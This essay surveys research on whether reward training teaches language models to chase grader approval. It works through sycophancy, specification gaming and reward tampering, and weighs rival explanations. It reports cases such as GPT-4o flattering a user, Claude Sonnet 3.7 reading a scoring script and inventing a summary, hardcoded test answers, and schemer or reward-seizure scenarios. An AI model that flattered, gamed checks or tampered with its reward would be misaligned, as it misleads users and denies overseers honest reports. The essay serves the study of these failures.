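# Do language models learn to please whoever scores them? Sycophancy, specification gaming and reward tampering

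## How models are scored, and three ways a score can mislead

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers give the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude a further stage of training by reward. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model or a set of automatic tests. This training makes models much more useful, but some of them also flatter users, pass tests without doing the work, argue people into accepting wrong answers, or interfere with the scoring.

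The approval hypothesis is that training teaches a model one general goal, which is to get a good verdict from its grader. On this view, sycophancy, specification gaming and reward tampering all come from that goal, and which one appears depends on who or what does the grading and how much of the scoring process the model can access. The question is how well experiments support this hypothesis over its rivals, which attribute the misbehaviour to separate habits, to a character that breaks rules, or simply to eagerness to finish the task.

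### Training by reward

In the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the web, without using scores. The resulting model continues documents. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

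Some of that difference comes from showing the model good answers to imitate. The rest comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning from scores. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F by switching a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the switch at random and the temperature swings. Actions that lead to reward become more likely, and after many rounds the thermostat learns a rule, which is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The reward shaped this rule, but the rule refers only to the temperature and the heater.

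For a language model, the "action" is a whole answer. A round usually consists of one prompt and one answer, and the grader gives it a single score. Because the score isn't broken down by part, the update raises or lowers the probability of everything in the answer together, the sound reasoning along with the flattering first line.

The update also depends on differences between scores. Developers typically sample several answers to the same prompt, score them, and shift the model's parameters towards the answers that did better. If every answer scores the same, the model learns nothing from them. Lambert notes that many teams therefore throw out practice problems that the starting model always or never solves and keep those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Reward can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the samples, so a flawed grader can make a high-scoring trick routine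 only if the model already uses it, even if rarely.

Training consists of many of these rounds, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can compare checkpoints to investigate when a behaviour first appeared and whether it grew.

### Learned graders and checkable outcomes

Suppose the prompt is to explain opportunity cost. There is no answer key, and a good explanation is clear, accurate and complete in ways that nobody can reduce to a rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback deals with this by asking people to compare. Raters (the human graders) see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those picks. The usual formula gives each answer a score r and sets

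P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. The reward model therefore estimates which answer people would choose, not whether an answer is right in itself.

Once the reward model exists, the raters drop out of the loop. In the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, the developers trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts and then trained the language model against it on about 31,000. In that last step the language model never meets a rater. It meets an imitation of one, and it maximises

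E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and the second term measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting point π_ref. The developers choose β. A large value keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase the score.

Training penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting version because the reward model is only an approximation. If optimised too hard against the reward model, the language model learns to produce answers that score well for bad reasons, such as wordy and confident replies or strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. The training score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and considers it unavoidable in principle when the reward comes from a learned model.

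Other tasks have an answer key. If a model is asked to add up the prime numbers below 20, a short program can pull the final number out of its reply and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the natural check is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on known inputs. If the task is to write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the tests might check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55, and give a reward only if all three hold. Training a model on checks like these is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It became central to the industry with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

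A program that grades by running tests gives the same answer the same score every time, and, as the handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, it "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". But it only works on tasks that can be checked this way, and open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be. Checks are also narrow. One that reads only the final answer gives a careful derivation and a lucky guess the same mark. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats every kind of grader as a lossy summary of what people want. Using a language model in place of the raters is also common, but its blind spots carry over into the scores.

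Training may use several of these graders on one model. The last stage of the R1 recipe, for example, combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. A model that learns something general about graders could therefore be learning it from more than one kind.

### Sycophancy, specification gaming and reward tampering

These kinds of misbehaviour differ in how much the model interferes with the process that produces its score. Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests, interferes least. Lambert's example dates from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. A user wrote that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model told them that this was incredibly powerful and that they were claiming an identity as God. Training can produce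 a reply like that without any fault in the scoring equipment, because a rater can read the whole answer and sincerely prefer it. The fault is in the preferences, which can give too much weight to being supportive or confident relative to being accurate.

Specification gaming exploits the gap between what a grader checks and what its designers intended. Many authors call it reward hacking, though some use that name only for cases during training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define it as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. In one of their cases, a model had to complete a set of small tasks and save the answers to a file. One task asked for a summary of an article, but the article's file was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this,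 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and got a high score with a made-up summary.

Unit tests have the same weakness. A function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and nonsense for every other number, passes all three Fibonacci tests above. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a less extreme case from training models to write Triton, a language for programming graphics processors. The task called for custom low-level code, but models passed the tests by calling ready-made components from a standard library.

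The definition doesn't mention motive, so an action counts as specification gaming if it scores well and nobody wanted it, whatever went on inside the model. By that standard sycophancy is a form of specification gaming, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues classify it that way. The separate terms are still useful, because flattery exploits a person's preferences, while the invented summary exploited a script.

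Reward tampering changes the process that produces the score, whereas sycophancy and specification gaming change only the work being scored. In the Fibonacci task, an agent with permission to edit files would be tampering if it deleted the line in the test file that checks fib(10). *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the fullest early treatment of the idea, explicitly excludes gaming a reward function. Its examples predate language-model agents. For instance, some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable enough agent could in theory give itself any score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the parts that an agent might tamper with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the reward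 model relies on, the code that implements it, and the place in memory that holds the final number.

The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because the remedies differ. Designers can counter gaming by writing a better test, but that does not stop an agent that can edit tests. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), which uses "wireheading" as an older word for tampering, argues that the remedy for tampering is to build systems in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

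Tampering is harder to define when the grader is human. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms shift their users' emotional state to collect more likes. They count this as tampering that already happens, if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, because users' reactions are part of the reward process. A chatbot that flatters a rater into a generous mood would seem to be tampering too, though few people would put it in the same category as deleting a test.

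The survey by Wang and colleagues arranges these behaviours on a similar scale, from sycophancy and other tricks that exploit surface features to test rewriting and reward tampering. They add that exploitation escalates along the scale as models grow more capable. This is a separate and much stronger claim, because sorting behaviours by reach doesn't show whether a sycophantic model is more likely to tamper with its reward.

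### Why good scores do not reveal the target

Suppose a grader gives high scores to exactly the answers its designers want. One model aims to write a correct Fibonacci function. Another aims to make the tests pass, and has worked out that writing a correct function is the way to do it. Both write the same code and get the same reward, and the update pushes both towards writing more code like that. Even after a million problems of this kind, the record of prompts, answers and scores is identical for the two models, so it can't show which model has which aim.

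Let r*(x, y) be the value that the designers would place on answer y to prompt x, and let s(x, y) be the score that the grader returns. The update uses only s. Pursuing s differs from pursuing r* only where r* − s, which Wang and colleagues call the proxy gap, is not zero. One of the tasks in the set by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a programming problem, has such a gap by design because one of its unit tests expects a wrong output. A model that aims to write a correct program will fail that test or say that the test is mistaken, while a model that aims for a high score will make it pass.

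The difference between a model that aims at the task and one that aims at a good verdict matters most after training, when the grader is gone or has been replaced. The first model continues with the task, while the second model's behaviour depends on whose verdict it thinks counts and what it thinks that judge would reward. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. The essay it follows up, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observes that competing theories of what drives AI systems, from a desire for reward itself to an almost arbitrary long-term goal, all rest on the same justification, which is that each motive would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours.

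Seeing a model cheat does not by itself show why it cheated. Suppose it does write the function with three stored answers. It may have been trying to get a favourable verdict from the grader. It may have picked up a habit of storing answers because that was rewarded in earlier rounds, and applied it here without considering a grader at all. Or it may have been so intent on finishing that it took the first route that looked like success. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something that matters to one and not to the others. The most direct candidate is the model's belief about what its grader rewards. If the behaviour changes when only that belief changes, the model is reward-seeking in the sense used in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

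## What the learned target could be

The approval hypothesis holds that a model learns to pursue a good verdict from its grader. That verdict could be the user's satisfaction in the conversation, a rater's considered opinion, a reward model's score, a pass on every test, or the score that the training software records. These mostly agree during training but can diverge later, and pursuing only some of them would lead a model from flattery to tampering.

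Saying that a model "wants" or "pursues" one of these targets means that its behaviour keeps tending towards that target when circumstances change. It implies nothing about whether the model has feelings.

### Five candidates

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might feign good behaviour during training, breaks scoring into steps. Software gathers information about what the model did, a grader turns that information into a reward, and the system stores the reward and uses it to update the model. Carlsmith groups these parts as "reward on the episode" because a model that does well on one in training is likely to do well on the others. An episode is roughly the work that one reward covers.

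These targets can conflict. Suppose a user asks for the Fibonacci function fib(n) and insists, wrongly, that fib(10) is 54 (it is 55). A model that makes the function return 54 and praises the user's memory will satisfy the user, but a rater who works out the sequence by hand will mark the answer down. The reward model could score the answer high or low, since it may have learned that raters like long, assured replies. The unit test for fib(10) will fail. If the model can write to the file where the system keeps its results, it can record a pass, and the stored score will be high despite the failed test and the rater's low mark.

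Models that pursue the stored score could still differ in what exactly they pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay on what a reward-trained model might come to care about, considers a model that pursues the particular number used to update its parameters. If that model found a bug that let it overwrite the number, it would do so even if the tests failed and the reward in the developers' logs stayed low. The essay also describes models that pursue only the reward credited to their current action. They behave exactly like models that pursue the reward for the whole episode as long as a single reward arrives at the end of the work, which is standard for language models. A goal further from the stored score is to be the version that developers deploy. A model with that goal would give up reward whenever a high score made its deployment less likely.

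A rater's opinion could also mean either the verdict the rater actually gives or the one they would give with full knowledge. Carlsmith repeats an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks an AI system whether it wants to help humans. The system could cheerfully say yes, or it could say that it wants many things, some of which don't help humans, and that it can't put all of its decision procedures into words. A rater would plausibly prefer the cheerful answer, even if the candid one were truer. A model that pursues the actual verdict would then give the cheerful answer, while one that pursues the fully informed verdict would give whichever answer is true.

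The approval hypothesis can explain sycophancy only if the model pursues the verdict raters actually give. A model that pursued a fully informed rater's verdict would have almost no reason to be sycophantic, because such a rater has little use for flattery. A model could also be sycophantic because it has simply absorbed the raters' tastes. Carlsmith adds that training penalises the candid reply in any model, including one that does not understand the scoring process.

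### Approval and the recorded score

A model that wants the rater to think well of its work and a model that wants a high number in the record will mostly behave alike until they get the chance to change the number. Everitt and colleagues work through a toy version of this difference. An agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal),

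where θ_d and θ_r are settings that can each be +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the right settings are θ_d = +1 and θ_r = −1. By mistake the game starts with them the other way round. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. If it steps on the tile that belongs to a setting, that setting flips.

Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will flip θ_d to +1, leave θ_r at +1, and push everything into the goal, which earns it 3 points per step. The designers would score the same outcome as 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent had let the user correct the settings, it could have earned at most 1.

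Everitt and colleagues then change what the agent optimises. One of their agents evaluates every plan with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by flipping a setting. Under certain assumptions, such an agent has no incentive to make the scoring more generous, but it may still have an incentive to prevent changes to the scoring. If it foresees that a correction would change its own later choices, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

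Another of their agents treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. If it knows that the feedback is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can, learns that the task is to collect diamonds, and does so. This agent is the closest match to a model that wants a person's real approval. Its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative, but Everitt and colleagues warn that even this could go wrong, for example if the agent forcefully interrogated the user.

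These results concern idealised planners. They show which targets would give an agent a reason to tamper, but not which target a language model learns. The same reasoning still applies to language models. If a model's target is a rater's good opinion of its work, it has reasons to flatter, hide mistakes and argue for wrong answers. Editing a log would not improve that opinion, and would damage it if the rater found out. If the target is a high recorded score, the model has a reason to edit the record whenever it can do so safely, and to flatter only where flattery raises the score.

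Developers can't ensure that a model learns the harmless target just by collecting approval instead of test results, because training optimises the recorded approval, which the model may be able to corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval of each action, received through a channel the agent can corrupt. If an action corrupts the channel and the feedback comes back high, ordinary training reinforces that action as though the supervisor had liked it. The paper proposes choosing two actions independently at each step, asking the supervisor about one and carrying out the other. The supervisor then judges a tampering action before the agent has had a chance to tamper, and any inflated feedback that comes later is credited to unrelated actions.

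### From flattery to tampering

The approval hypothesis therefore has a gap. If human raters have taught a model to tell people what they want to hear, that training has not taught it to pursue a number in a file. Its sycophancy alone is no reason to expect it to delete a failing test.

The gap would close if the model was always pursuing the recorded score and used flattery to raise it. It would also close if the model had a broader target that included both pleasing people and raising the score, something like doing well by the standards of whatever is currently judging the work. Redwood Research allows for this broader target. Its notion of reward includes "performing well according to the training criteria", and it extends much of its analysis to a messier model that pursues only a rough sense of scoring well on the task. Such a model would please a person who was judging it, and would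 try to raise the score if only the score counted.

A target this broad can account for almost any misbehaviour after the fact. We can explain flattery by saying the model treated the user as its judge, and rewritten tests by saying it treated the test script as its judge. We can derive a prediction from the broad version only if we specify beforehand what the model treats as its grader and what it believes that grader rewards.

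### Reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic scorer in a test, or a monitor that watches the model after release. Earlier authors often restricted the term "reward-seeking" to reward during training.

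Both halves of the definition matter because a program can collect a lot of reward without representing a grader at all. The paper's example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It found an unintended way to score highly, but it had no concept of a scorer whose preferences might change.

A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, provides an example closer to the definition. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, and the model may have taken the block for an instruction. Still, it shows what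 reward-seeking would look like when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

According to the paper, reward-seeking depends on context, so the researchers treat it as a property of a model on a given kind of input. A model might follow rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat, then reason explicitly about graders when it gets a coding task that resembles its training. This complicates the approval hypothesis, which attributes several kinds of misbehaviour to one target. Evidence that a model is reward-seeking when it writes code doesn't establish whether its flattery in conversation has the same source.

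A reward-seeker can also be terminal, pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake, or instrumental, pursuing it to protect or advance some other objective. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with engineers at a widget factory. One wants to make good widgets, another loves getting good performance reviews, and a third wants good reviews in order to get a raise and buy a nicer house. An instrumental reward-seeker might want to avoid modification or gain influence later. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it plays along with training in order to gain power for itself or for other AI systems, and he notes that a model could in principle have other motives, such as wanting its designers to get raises.

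The Apollo and OpenAI definition deliberately does not distinguish between these two types, because both adjust their behaviour to the grader as long as there is oversight. Without oversight, their behaviour can differ. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that can no longer affect what it cares about. For a terminal reward-seeker with no grader, the approval it was pursuing is undefined, and nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intended. The paper suggests that in the limit a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process. That prediction goes beyond the definition because it also requires the model to care more about the score than about the grader's opinion.

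Reward-seeking and reward hacking overlap, but a model can show either without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests so that the testing software skips them. That is reward hacking, but the model may do it from a narrow learned rule, without considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker, on the other hand, will do honest work if its grader rewards honest work and checks for it carefully. A reward-seeker also doesn't have to engage in metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described, because everything it believes about the grader may come from the task description.

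### The rivals

The most modest alternative to a single learned goal is a bundle of learned habits. On this view, a model flatters because flattery was rewarded in conversations, and skips tests because skipping them was rewarded on coding tasks. The behaviours have only their training method in common. Redwood Research uses the word "kludge" for a collection of motives like this that together produce high-scoring behaviour, and gives storing the expected answers to faulty test cases as an example of a rote pattern. It suspects that such patterns are less dangerous than a pursuit of reward, because they involve less ambition and hold together only in familiar circumstances. Habits should respond to familiar cues and persist after they are no longer rewarded. The weakness of this explanation is that a large enough set of habits, each tuned to its own cues, can imitate a single goal in every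 situation that training covered. The two can be distinguished only in unfamiliar situations, where a model that pursues a goal should find new means and a model that runs on habits should repeat old ones.

The second rival explanation is that training changes the model's character. After its first stage of training, a model can continue text by every kind of writer. Later training narrows this to one character, usually a helpful assistant. If that training keeps rewarding cheating, it may shift the model towards a character who cheats. Such a character should also misbehave where there is nothing to score. The Apollo and OpenAI paper cites experiments in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The paper presents this as a sign that the models had learned to treat the grader's approval as separate from the task, but a rule-breaking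 character would produce the same result. This explanation fits sycophancy less well, since flattery usually breaks no rule.

The least sinister possibility is that the model learns zeal to finish the task. A zealous model pursues the task as it understands it, but gives too little weight to limits on how it may do so. If it takes "finished" to mean that the tests pass, it may break those limits to make them pass. It needs no concept of a grader, but it is hard to tell apart from a reward-seeker because graders of coding work mostly reward finishing.

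One task in the Apollo and OpenAI paper shows how someone might tell a reward-seeking agent from one that is zealous about finishing its task. The agent needs a particular tool to complete a program, and it can get access only by promising its supervisor never to use the tool. A zealous agent will make the promise and break it, and so will a reward-seeker that believes its grader rewards finished programs. The two should behave differently only if both believe that the grader rewards honesty above completion, because the reward-seeker then has a reason to keep its promise.

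### What each explanation predicts

The table compares these explanations across six situations. It splits the approval hypothesis into its two main readings, in which the learned target is either the grader's good opinion or a high recorded score.

| Situation | Wants the grader's good opinion | Wants a high recorded score | Learned habits | Rule-breaking character | Zeal to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
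| Flattering a user | Yes, if it takes the user for its grader or thinks the grader likes flattery | Only where flattery raises the score | Yes, in conversations like those in training | No clear prediction | No, unless pleasing the user is the task |
| Passing a wrong unit test | Yes if only the test judges; less likely if a person will read the code | Yes | Yes, if similar tricks paid before | Yes, and may hide it | Yes, if "finished" means that tests pass |
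| Searching for the scoring script | Yes, to find out what the grader wants | Yes | Only where it resembles past tasks | Possibly, along with other snooping | Mainly when stuck |
| Altering the score | No | Yes, if it can | Only if training rewarded it | Possibly, along with other sabotage | No, because the task would remain undone |
| Working with no grader present | Unclear; may slacken or act as if graded | Unclear, for the same reason | Same habits continue | Still breaks rules | Same effort, same shortcuts |
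| Being told that the grader's taste has changed | Changes to match | Changes to match | Little or no change | Little or no change | No change, unless it alters what counts as finished |

These entries describe pure types, but Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives. A model could easily flatter out of habit and also look for scoring scripts on purpose.

Passing an incorrect unit test does the least to distinguish the explanations, because all of them can predict it. Flattery distinguishes them only slightly better. Altering the score distinguishes them better still, because only the explanation that the model learned to aim for a high recorded score directly predicts it.

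Redwood Research describes an experiment it calls an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should in theory take the offer, even if it knows the developers may then decide not to release it, while a model that wants to be deployed should refuse. But a reward-seeking model may also refuse if it doubts the offer and expects the developers to interrupt it and train the behaviour away, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model has no interest in the score.

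Behaviour without a grader is also hard to interpret. A reward-seeker may keep working as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, because training is the only case in which it can get reward. Redwood Research contrasts this with a model whose interest in reward scales with how likely it thinks it is to be in training, so that its other motives guide its behaviour once it believes training is over. Steady work without a grader is therefore consistent with a zealous model, a decent one, or a reward-seeker that always acts as though it is being graded.

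Changing the grader's taste most clearly distinguishes reward-seeking from all its rivals, but the result can still be ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that its grader now prefers double quotation marks in code, and starts using them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users want the same thing and be trying to serve them. Redwood Research describes a possible model of the second sort, which sees itself as a helpful assistant but which training has led to believe that users want whatever earns reward. It would look like a reward-seeker most of the time, but might behave better if someone convinced it that this belief was wrong. Researchers who change a model's beliefs about its grader therefore also have to tell it that users or developers want the opposite. Even then, a change of taste can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's good opinion from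 one that wants a high recorded score, because both would follow the new taste. To tell those two apart, researchers have to give the model a chance to change the recorded score without changing the grader's opinion.

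## Why training might select approval as the target

Some researchers expect training by reward to produce models that aim at the grader's verdict, whatever the developers had in mind. The argument rests on how the training works and has four steps:

1. A good verdict is the one thing that all rewarded episodes share.
2. A capable model can represent its grader, which means it has some internal notion of what scores its work and what scores well.
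3. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and then supplying it, earns reward in more environments than any narrow trick.
4. Training therefore tends to strengthen that strategy over its competitors.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI make a short version of this argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They predict that further reinforcement learning will make models more likely to discover the strategy and rely on it. They also expect models that better understand their own situation to discover it more easily, even with the same amount of training.

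### What rewarded episodes share

Every rewarded episode received a good verdict from the scorer, almost by definition, because the reward is the verdict. The claim that these episodes have nothing else in common is doubtful.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raises this problem in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. As long as the three always occur together, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns to pursue. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers mention a real case in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right through the level instead of pursuing the coin or the reward.

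More varied training strengthens the argument that models learn to seek approval, because a model trained on both mazes and sonnets won't find a cue such as a red object in both. Turner accepts that a broad curriculum could reinforce thinking about reward across many tasks, while it reinforces maze-solving only in mazes. But he argues that the same curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. His argument has some force for language models, because the prompt usually states the task. The goal of doing what the prompt asks covers mazes and sonnets as well as the goal of getting a good verdict does, and the two lead to different behavior only where the grader makes a mistake.

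Training could also select a consequence of a good score as the target, rather than the score itself. A model that aimed to be deployed would do well in training too, so Redwood Research doesn't regard pursuit of reward as especially privileged among such goals.

### Strengthening what is already there

Turner mainly objects to the idea that a model will learn to pursue whatever training rewards. He doubts that reinforcement learning will usually produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

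His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is recognising, grabbing and carrying trash as it works, and the button press makes that behaviour more likely in similar situations. Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Nothing in its history has strengthened plans to get the button pressed, so it has no particular reason to press the button itself. It even has a reason not to, because if it trained itself to care about button presses, it would stop putting trash away, which is what it now tends to do.

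Turner also rejects the general inference that selecting for something produces agents that pursue it. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans mostly pursue other things. Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume an agent that explores far more widely than any real one could. Turner says that if the theorems applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it.

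Turner originally claimed in his 2022 essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He later corrected this, because it isn't true in general of the training methods he was discussing. Reward instead makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The objection still holds, because a model has to track its grader at least occasionally before reward can strengthen its tendency to do so.

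Turner describes how this could happen. If a person eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding", the reward will strengthen that thought along with the eating, and the person will act for the sake of reward more often. So it matters whether a model has thoughts like this when reinforcement learning begins. The trash robot doesn't, but a language model might, because it has already read a great deal about rewards, exams and unit tests. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case.

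He returned to it in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, where he withdrew an earlier argument that a model wouldn't know about reward early enough for pursuing it to become its main goal. Language models understand the concept before reinforcement learning starts. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will pursue reward directly. Even so, he predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that both interferes with its reward signal to raise it and, across varied tasks, chooses a higher signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time.

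That prediction concerns a model whose goal is a high recorded score. Turner counts storing the answers to unit tests as specification gaming, and he says his objection was never about that. A model could therefore learn what its grader rewards and produce it, without tampering with the reward signal, and his prediction would still be correct. His objection is much stronger against the claim that models will learn to tamper than against the claim that they will learn to seek approval.

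The Apollo and OpenAI researchers are more confident that models will represent their graders. They argue that the user, the developer and the grader are natural concepts for any capable model, because the user talks to it, the developer shapes it and the grader determines its reward. They expect these concepts to become sharper as models improve. But a model with a concept of its grader can still misjudge it. The researchers note that current frontier models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, and these mistakes reduce the reward the strategy earns.

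### An invented example with 100 episodes

Suppose a training run has 100 coding episodes, each scored 0 or 1. In 90 of them the tests are right. In the other 10, a test expects a wrong output, so a correct program scores 0 and a program written to fit the test scores 1. A model that always writes correct programs would earn 90 points, and one that always writes what the tests accept would earn 100.

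Three models that program equally well go through this training. The first aims at the task and always writes the correct program. The second tracks the grader: it works out what the tests will accept and writes that. The third writes correct programs but has a habit of copying any expected output that appears in the prompt. This habit doesn't lower its score when the tests are right, and it raises its score in the 4 faulty episodes whose prompts show the wrong output.

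| Model | 90 correct tests | 4 faulty tests, output shown | 6 faulty tests, output hidden | Total | Total if all 100 tests are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the task | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Has one habit | 90 | 4 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Tracks the grader | 90 | 4 | 6 | 100 | 100 |

The model that tracks the grader scores 10 points higher than the model that aims at the task and 6 points higher than the model with the habit. The whole lead comes from the faulty tests, because the three models score the same on the other 90.

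The table also assumes that the model never misjudges its grader. If it misjudges the grader, and so loses the point, in a share m of all episodes, it scores 100 × (1 − m). It then beats the model that aims at the task only if m is below 10%, and it beats the model with the habit only if m is below 6%. More generally, if a share e of the tests is faulty and the habit exploits a share h of all tests, tracking the grader pays better than the habit only when

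m < e − h.

The more faulty tests a model's habits cover, the less extra reward it can gain by tracking the grader. Two more habits that each exploit 3 of the remaining faulty tests would bring the total to 100, and the habits together would then earn exactly as much as tracking the grader. Whether tracking the grader beats narrow tricks therefore depends on how varied the faults are. A few habits will cover a few recurring faults, but if a training run has thousands of environments that fail in different ways, habits will keep missing new faults that a model which studies its grader could exploit the first time it encounters them.

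Habits may also appear sooner than grader tracking. Suppose the developers sample eight answers per prompt, and the untrained model copies a displayed output in 1 answer out of 20 but works out what a faulty test accepts in only 1 out of 1,000. The 4 prompts that suit the habit produce 32 answers, with about an 81% chance that at least one copies the output. All 10 faulty prompts produce 80 answers, with about an 8% chance that at least one comes from tracking the grader. Once the model copies routinely, every answer to those 4 prompts scores 1, so it learns nothing more from them. Tracking the grader would then score higher on only the other 6 prompts.

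This head start for habits may not last. Each pass through the data produces 48 answers to the 6 remaining prompts. The chance that at least one of them tracks the grader is about 5% per pass, but it exceeds 99% over 100 passes. In a long training run, rarity mostly delays a strategy, unless the model never uses it or other habits cover the remaining faults first.

The example understates the advantage of tracking the grader, because real prompts leave out details such as the exact format the tests expect. A model that guesses what the tests check will lose fewer points even when the tests are right.

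### When the grader makes no mistakes

If the developers fix all 10 faulty tests, every model scores 100, as the last column of the table shows, so reward no longer favours any of them. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong target is to train it on a wider range of cases. But the Apollo and OpenAI researchers point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on the new cases too.

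Accurate tests slightly favour a model that aims at the task over one that aims at approval if the second sometimes misjudges its grader, because its misjudgements can only lose it points. This advantage shrinks as models get better at predicting their graders.

When reward can't separate two models, something else has to determine which one training produces. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris address this in their behavioral selection model (2025). They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, the bits of processing that drive its actions. For each pattern, they ask how far the actions it drives in training cause it to survive and shape the model's behaviour after release. This partly answers Turner, because they don't assume that reward creates a desire for reward and ask only which patterns would do best once they exist.

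Selecting for behaviour doesn't single out approval as the target, because several rival motives, including a well-tuned bundle of habits, can also produce the behaviour that training favours most. Which motive emerges depends on their other properties, which Redwood Research calls "implicit priors".

Training may favour a single goal over many habits, because a pattern that applies everywhere gets strengthened in more circumstances than one that applies only to faulty tests with a displayed output. Training may also favour simpler solutions in general. A model that pursues reward only as a means to long-term power also has a single goal, but it needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "do this only while it serves the plan". If training never uses the part about abandoning reward, the model may lose it. Redwood Research presents these as possibilities and says it is far from certain that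 training will produce models with any goal of this kind. A preference for general patterns also doesn't favour approval over doing the task, because a model that tries to do what each prompt asks has a single general goal too.

The outcome also depends on how the model behaves when this training starts. It has usually learned to imitate helpful answers first, so most of its samples already attempt the task as stated. If the grader is accurate, the updates put little pressure on the model to change that, or to stop reasoning about tests if it already does so often.

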